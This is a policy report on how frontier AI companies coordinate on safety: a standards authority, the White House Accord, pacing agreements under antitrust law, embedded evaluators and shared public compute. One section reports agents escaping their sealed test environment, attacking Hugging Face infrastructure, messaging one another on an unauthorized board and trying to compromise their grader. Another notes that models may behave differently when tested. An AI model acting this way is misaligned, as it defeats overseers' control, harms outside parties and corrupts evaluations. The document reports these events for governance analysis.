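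The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The administration told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies now plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

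It would have four main jobs.

- Support tests by third parties before a model's release.
- Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Spell out what the laboratories' existing voluntary promises require in practice.
- Certify independent auditors.

The companies have not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

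The new authority would be weaker than FINRA, to which it has been compared. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. The new authority would have no such legal backing or federal supervision, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remain undefined. A company that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models.

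Membership is the other difficulty. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if the authority judged their models capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this arrangement would become a barrier to entry, with open-model developers having to follow standards they had no part in writing. Meta's absence is partly its own choice, since Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

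The working group has considered people from outside the companies for senior posts, including Beth Barnes, who runs the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Commerce Department's center. Both could make the authority more credible if the founding companies could not dismiss them. Some people on the list had not yet been approached. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was skeptical of the idea and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to respond to public worry.

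### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies, as did Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

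The 308-word Accord describes four "layers of controls and audits" for any company that trains and deploys frontier models. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company should do | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
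| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and creates no agency to supervise compliance, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also does not specify who the auditors should be or what they should test. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator objects that the companies merely "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody could prove a breach.

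The Accord's closing lines are firmer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A signatory that told investors it was following the Accord while ignoring it might face a claim for misleading them, although nobody has brought one.

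Little of the Accord concerns joint research. Each company controls and audits itself, and their only shared commitment is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If the three laboratories launch their standards authority, those meetings could bring its work to Meta and xAI, which are not among its founders.

The December dates let outsiders partly check a promise that was otherwise vague. By February, they could confirm whether each company had hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor was any good. The pace of model releases is another problem. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. An auditor who reported once a year would mostly describe models the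 company had already replaced.

Further federal action may follow. A new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates policy across government, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the beginning of February, just after the last of the Accord's deadlines.

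### SEMATECH

AI consortia are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from the computer chip industry. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing market share to Japanese competitors founded SEMATECH, a research consortium. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow considered two ways such a consortium might affect research spending. It could raise total spending by committing members to useful research that each would otherwise leave to the others, or lower it by letting members stop duplicating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow compared how research spending changed at member companies and at other American chipmakers after SEMATECH began. They estimated that membership reduced the members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, which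 fits reduced duplication.

The member chipmakers seem to have learned as much for less money, which was probably good for them. The evidence on how much they learned is weaker, because Irwin and Klenow measured spending rather than discoveries. The members also chose to join, so they may have differed from other chipmakers in ways the comparison could not fully account for.

The same saving could be dangerous in AI. Suppose five developers each spend $100 million on very similar safety tests. If they pool the work and spend $100 million in total, they save $400 million without losing any knowledge. But if they spend the savings on larger training runs, the consortium helps fund the race. It should therefore require members to maintain their safety budgets and spend the savings on safety problems that nobody is working on yet.

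SEMATECH also struggled to find work that its members would share. It planned to develop manufacturing processes jointly, but the members guarded their best processes, so it shifted toward helping their suppliers build better equipment. Joint AI research may shift in the same way toward shared tools, such as secure test environments and evaluation software. These tools would be useful, but the hardest problem is how to train a safe model, and the knowledge needed for that is closest to the companies' trade secrets.

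Smaller chipmakers complained as well. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, attacked SEMATECH as a club that used public money to help large companies. Federal funding ended in 1996, but the members continued without it, so they evidently thought the work was worth paying for.

### Who takes part, and a verdict

The membership of these schemes varies widely. In November 2026 six countries, including Canada and France, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that malfunction, but it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises.

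| Scheme | Companies taking part | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI |
| 2025 cross-testing | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI |
| Planned standards authority | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta and many open-model developers, at least at first |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft |
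| Paris call | Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and six others | Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every row. No Chinese developer belongs to any of the first four schemes, although Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models.

Joint research is a modest improvement on open competition by the survival standard. Shared threat information can make model weights harder to steal, and shared tests can reveal flaws that several companies have in common. Felstead also expects that working together would make rivals less hostile, which would lower the risk in most race models. But joint research gives nobody the power to pause a dangerous project, and it doesn't change the number of risky training runs. Participating companies can also quit when they are furthest ahead, which is when their cooperation would matter most.

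It does better on legitimacy, mainly because it gives its members little power over anyone else. That would change if customers, insurers or governments required the members' standards, because a few large companies would then write rules for competitors who had no vote. The planned authority could reduce this danger by giving seats to smaller developers and people outside the industry, publishing its standards in draft, and letting a government body overrule it.

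A consortium has good reasons to keep Chinese and open-model developers out of discussions about unpatched security flaws, since a leak could help attackers. It has much less reason to withhold incident reports and basic safety tests from them, because an accident in a laboratory outside the group could harm its members too.

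## Agreements between competitors to slow down, and competition law

Companies that share incident reports still decide for themselves what to build and when, while companies in a pacing agreement each commit to limit how fast they raise their models' capabilities. Competition law treats the two very differently, because customers usually gain when rivals pool knowledge and usually lose when rivals agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly. Companies that agreed to slow down frontier AI would have to persuade a court that competition itself had become dangerous, and American courts have rejected similar arguments.

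### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, when about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their sealed computing environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of them ran an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra.

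Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can organize themselves around a goal nobody gave them, but weaker evidence for his timetable, which depends on how fast capabilities grow. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer.

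Amodei saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He therefore proposed three steps to slow development without stopping it.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
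2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call the same day. Amodei left the details of the second step open. Holland & Knight suggests a checkpoint system in which, if a model could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate, its developer could not continue until the model passed specified alignment tests. The companies could also limit their compute, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or their use of AI to improve AI.

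### What embedded evaluators could check

A company's rivals can see when it releases a model but not what it is training. An embedded evaluator could read the records of training runs, question the staff, and find out which models the company uses in its own research. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo is a nonprofit-style testing group that sells its services, so it stands to gain from more embedding, but the incident did involve an unreleased model, which supports its argument. Late tests also miss how a company uses and monitors a model internally, and a model may behave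 differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims that a developer makes. This would suit pacing agreements well, because an evaluator with access to the records could disprove a claim like "we have run no training above this size since March", whereas "our model will not deceive us" is very hard to disprove.

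A limit on compute might not slow a company down, because it can raise capabilities without using more compute if it finds a more efficient way to train. An evaluator who could count chips but not examine the model's design might confirm that a company had kept to the limit even though its models were improving as fast as before. Limits on measured capabilities would avoid this problem, but evaluators would then have to trust the tests.

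### How far the companies have kept the promise

Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted outside evaluators, on quite different terms.

| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with four organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced 15 October 2026 | Agreements signed 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees with company hardware and office space | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject |
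| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever each agreed assessment needs |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Short pilots, no access to Slack, and limits on which staff evaluators can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Terms vary, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

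The details about Anthropic come from a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters had reported that week that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and a source told it that Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

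Mowshowitz, who describes OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the program falls well short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers who recently left the company also see the program as a retreat and say its structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

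OpenAI says the program fulfills its commitments under the White House Accord, which may be true, but the program could not verify a pacing agreement. If a company promised to train more slowly for a year, inspectors would need the right to see any of its large training runs throughout that year. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to allowing this, but inspectors could not see model architecture, which would make gains from better designs harder to detect.

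The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed some evaluators, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called pooled or government funding a better system. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's minimum share is $200 million a year, about what it spent on compute and infrastructure every four days in early 2026.

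Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR can publish an embarrassing report, but it can't fine a company or order it to stop. Publicity might still be enough to hold companies to an agreement that their rivals were watching, since a public finding that one company had broken it would free the others from it.

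### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade, so the Supreme Court has read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints. Courts use two methods to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Most agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could make alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

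Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. They include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers, or cut output solely to reduce competition. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

An agreement that is illegal per se remains illegal even if its purpose is good. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' fees, even though higher fees might have attracted better lawyers. Safety arguments have also failed under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, calling the argument "nothing less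 than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He adds that courts might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers. Courts do not treat every limit on output as illegal per se. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play at all. The association still lost, and AI companies would find it hard to use the same reasoning, because they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

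### What the research act protects

Congress passed the law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, because companies feared that joint research would get them sued. It requires courts to judge joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason. Ventures that promptly notify the government also pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of the triple damages usual in other antitrust cases. If a court found that an illegal agreement had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the companies would owe $1.2 billion with the act's protection and $3.6 billion without it.

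The act does not make harmful agreements legal, and it covers only certain kinds of cooperation. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's own secrets. It also generally excludes agreements about how members sell products the venture did not make. A joint laboratory to study alignment would therefore be covered, but a promise that no member will train a larger model closely matches the research restrictions Congress excluded.

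### Three agreements compared

The table applies this law to three things that frontier developers might agree to do.

| Agreement | What members promise | How a court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | To tell each other about attacks and accidents | Lawful in most cases | Revealing unreleased capabilities or launch dates |
| Common testing standard | To run the same tests and publish the results | Rule of reason | Refusing release to any model that fails, or shutting out rivals |
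| Joint cap on training | To keep training runs below a set size for a year | Possibly illegal per se | Secrecy, or a cap with no end date |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk, as long as they left out prices, costs, output and business plans. The next year Congress exempted some of this sharing from antitrust law for a limited term. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the 2014 statement a useful model for reports of AI incidents, but says it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. The line between technical and competitive information would not always be clear, because a report that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment would also reveal to competitors how capable that model was.

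**A testing standard.** A common test helps buyers compare models, so a court would probably weigh that benefit against any harm. Since 2004 the research act has also protected organizations that write standards, if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. This protection does not cover the companies that take part. The authority planned by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably need a much broader membership to qualify. Members could also be liable for misusing the standard-setting process. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a maker of plastic electrical pipe sue steel-pipe companies that had packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. Developers of open models could bring a similar case if closed developers wrote a standard that only closed models could pass.

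Felstead compares several versions of a pausing scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a dangerous-capability test, and other developers stop work on similar models.

- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
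- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is high.

The commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to work also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed to restrict competition. Shared evaluators could add to this legal risk by passing one company's plans to another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need strict rules to prevent this.

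### The lawsuit and the conditional offers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged slowdown could have harmed paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they must allege more than similar behavior by competitors and a bare claim that they conspired. Three executives publicly supported slowing down on the same day, but publicly endorsing an idea is not a commitment to a rival, and Google's chief executive was not one of the three. The earlier private talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body might help the plaintiffs more, though talks about standards need not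 involve the pace of development. It may also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything, because a group of companies that included three of the four defendants released a dozen models in the six weeks to 18 November.

Conditional offers to slow down also carry legal risk. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead. It said that pausing alone would change which company was in front without creating wider deliberation. A conditional offer avoids that problem, but a similar offer about prices led to an FTC case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, which was settled in 2006. Its chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, even though nobody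 had accepted it. Anthropic's offer has a much better purpose and would be harder to call a ploy, but if a rival accepted it by pausing, the result would be close to the kind of agreement the law condemns.

It is also unclear how much the companies are offering. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Amodei has so far called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. This leaves open whether he would want a pause if those states also stopped.

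Companies remain free to slow down by themselves. According to Common Dreams, Amodei says Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is modest evidence that a leading company will accept some delay without a promise from its rivals. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how much of the delay it would have needed anyway.

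### What officials have said

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Current and former officials were skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products.

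Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate work on safety, and said that anyone from a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

The officials are clearly right that companies need no exemption to share information about threats. But none of these statements resolves the hardest question, which is how competitors could agree to a joint cap on training. Amodei wants the companies to consider such a cap, but existing law probably forbids it.

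In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies had withdrawn the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and in February 2026 they opened a public inquiry about replacing them. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, responded that agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. A joint cap on training would do at least one of these. The agencies had apparently published no AI guidance by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the companies needed any.

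European law would probably be no more lenient. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that the European Commission can act against competitors that coordinate or exchange sensitive information without a formal agreement. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, which restricted technical progress rather than prices. European law excuses agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if customers get a fair share of the benefit and some competition remains. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to argue that safer AI later is an improvement on stronger AI now. The diesel case would not help them, because the carmakers' slowdown harmed the public.

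### A waiver, guidance or public control

The case for a waiver is that even if the Justice Department and the FTC approved of a pause, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still take the companies to court for years and demand triple damages. A careful lawyer might advise against joining for that reason alone, whether or not the courts eventually upheld the pause. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions to prevent its use as cover for ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption. The Defense Production Act may provide a partial model. It gives companies an antitrust defense for carrying out agreements that federal officials approve and supervise for national defense, and the government used it during the Covid pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

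Supporters of guidance think the companies have more room than they admit. Miller, a lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow collective safety work with varying degrees of protection. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Guidance is quick and easy to change, but it only describes how the agencies intend to act, and courts do not have to follow it. The people behind it may also change. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

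Critics of private control object to the companies setting the pace at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and argues that his moral concerns and his company's interests cannot be aligned. A post archived by The Code, apparently from someone at Anthropic, responds to the charge that the company wants to keep rivals out. The writer favors a version of pacing that would slow the very best models but not companies that are catching up, which would hurt the leaders' business.

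That answer is fairly strong on competition grounds but creates a safety problem. If only the leaders slow down, the others catch up, and judging by the race models, close races can be the most dangerous. The cap would need to cover each follower as it approached the frontier. The followers might then reasonably ask why they were bound by an agreement they had not negotiated.

Felstead points out that a law limiting the pace of AI development would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei's principles for legislation include such limits. The companies could campaign for the law together, because the Supreme Court has long held that competitors may jointly ask the government for rules that restrict competition. But such a law might take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would apply only 18 months after it passed,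 and Amodei's warning in September was about the following 6 to 12 months.

A supervised agreement could fill the gap. The companies would publish its terms, federal officials would attend the negotiations and could end the agreement, and Congress would shield only conduct within those terms from antitrust liability. This protection should expire after perhaps a year unless Congress renewed it. It would also require a statute, unless the Defense Production Act could cover such an agreement, but a short law with one purpose might pass sooner than comprehensive regulation of frontier AI.

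### Judging pacing agreements by the two standards

By the survival standard, a pacing agreement could do more than joint research, because it lets a careful company delay a model without falling behind the other members. It could also produce a pause at the critical time if the members had agreed beforehand what would trigger the pause and who would decide. The agreement does little to protect model weights, and it reduces the number of dangerous attempts only if it limits training rather than releases. It would not cover developers in China until the third of Amodei's steps succeeded, so the members could safely slow down only as far as their lead allowed.

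The benefit is mostly potential at present, because no frontier developer has publicly signed a binding agreement to limit its training, and the evaluators at OpenAI could not have told whether the company was complying with one. Embedded evaluators are still worth having because they can find faults in training that late tests would miss, and a company does not need an antitrust exemption to admit them.

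An unpublished agreement between a few companies does badly by the legitimacy standard. Those companies would be deciding how fast a technology that affects everyone should advance, with no law authorizing them, no notice to customers and no say for smaller developers. Publishing the agreement, putting it under government supervision and letting outsiders challenge its terms would make it considerably more legitimate, and a statute would be better still. An expiry date may be the most important protection, because a slower race also saves the leading companies money, and they might want to keep the agreement after the danger that justified it had passed.

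## Public computing power shared by competing teams

A pacing agreement limits what companies do with chips they own or rent. Governments could instead put chips under the control of a public or jointly owned body. Competing teams would apply for time on them, and each would train its own model rather than share one. Astronomers and physicists have shared expensive instruments for decades, but they had no private ones to use instead. AI developers have their own chips, which limits how far a public body can restrain them.

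### Subsidies, state laboratories and caps

A subsidy also helps teams get compute, but each team chooses where to buy it, and the government has little control after paying. A body that runs shared machines can see how many chips a job uses and can stop the job. A state laboratory also runs machines, but it employs the researchers and chooses what they work on. A cap on private compute limits how many chips a company may use but doesn't provide any. A government can share compute, impose a cap, or do both.

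Real programs do not fit these categories neatly. The European Union plans to buy time on machines that private consortia will build and operate. This public spending will make the investment less risky by providing an "anchor customer," according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. The arrangement is close to a subsidy with conditions.

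### Rivals on one instrument

The James Webb Space Telescope shows how competition for a shared machine can work. For its fourth year of observing, astronomers submitted more than 2,300 proposals requesting about nine times the available hours. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals without seeing who wrote them, and universities cannot buy a higher ranking. Winners usually have exclusive access to their data for up to a year.

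CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets two large teams compete on one particle collider. The ATLAS and CMS teams built different detectors and analyze their data separately. In July 2012 both announced that they had found a particle that looked like the Higgs boson, and their agreement made the discovery much more convincing. In December 2015 both reported hints of another new particle, but the hints disappeared when they collected more data. AI teams on a shared computer could check one another's safety claims in a similar way, especially if the operator gave rivals computing time to repeat the tests.

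CERN also had time to investigate some people's fear that its collider would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Before the collider started in 2008, CERN published a review by physicists, who concluded that it was safe. Nobody else had such a powerful collider, so no rival could have overtaken CERN during the review. An AI developer using a public computer could fall behind a company with its own chips while waiting for a similar review.

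### The programs in late 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on federally funded supercomputers and on services that companies donate. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but is becoming permanent. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners so far. A new operations center will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), but NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out spending it on new machines.

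*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips available in January 2026. The newest federally funded ones total 1,360 H100-class chips across five sites. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is now a common unit of AI computing power. Nvidia, Amazon and Google, three of the six cloud companies on the list, had paused their contributions.

The EU has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centers that support small companies and researchers. They are in 16 countries and represent an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU now wants up to seven much larger gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 H100-equivalent chips each and three with at least 100,000. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* puts the public money at up to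 €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the European Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion itself.

Progress has been slow. Bids were due on 12 November, but the Commission had received none by late October, according to unnamed sources cited in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The deadline moved to 3 December, and then to 4 February 2027 for smaller sites and 30 December for larger ones. The winners would sign contracts in 2027 and then have up to 18 months to start operating, so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

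The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, uses AI to speed up science. More than 15 agencies take part, with about $5 billion in research investment, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), and 342 organizations have access to its shared platform. The department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). Teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

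Lux, the first new supercomputer for Genesis, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD chips. The laboratory leases and operates Lux, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). About half of Lux's computing time goes to Genesis and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

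A "CERN for AI" is still a proposal, and its name is misleading. CERN provides a machine to rival teams. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution that would need €30–35 billion over its first three years and would earn some income by licensing technology and renting out compute. The licensing income implies that it would develop its own technology, so it would be closer to a jointly owned laboratory that rents out spare machines.

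### How far these programs are from the frontier

Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 31 million H100 chip-hours. The run used well under half of the 10^26 operations at which Biden's order began to apply, and the largest training runs have grown since. The table shows how long one team would need to repeat Meta's run with the whole computer to itself, assuming the chips worked equally efficiently everywhere.

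| Computer | H100 equivalents | Available | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest federal chips | 1,360 | Now | 2.6 years |
| Genesis's half of Lux | About 5,000 | Now | 8 to 9 months |
| Largest EU AI factories | Up to about 25,000 | From 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Larger gigafactory, first phase | At least 40,000 | About 2028 | 1 month |
| Larger gigafactory, full size | At least 100,000 | Later, if funded | 13 days |
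| xAI's Colossus when it opened | 100,000 | 2024 (private) | 13 days |

The figure for Lux is based on its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives this as 20 exaflops, about 10,000 times the speed of an H100. The estimate for NAIRR is too high because NAIRR's chips are in five places and cannot easily work together on one model.

The EU's largest planned sites, the gigafactories, would match the 2024 size of xAI's Colossus cluster several years later, and xAI doubled Colossus within months of opening it. Most of the public money for the gigafactories would come from the EU's 2028–2035 budget. Public users would get only part of each site. If governments paid for a third of a 100,000-chip site and received a third of its computing time, their users would share the equivalent of about 33,000 chips.

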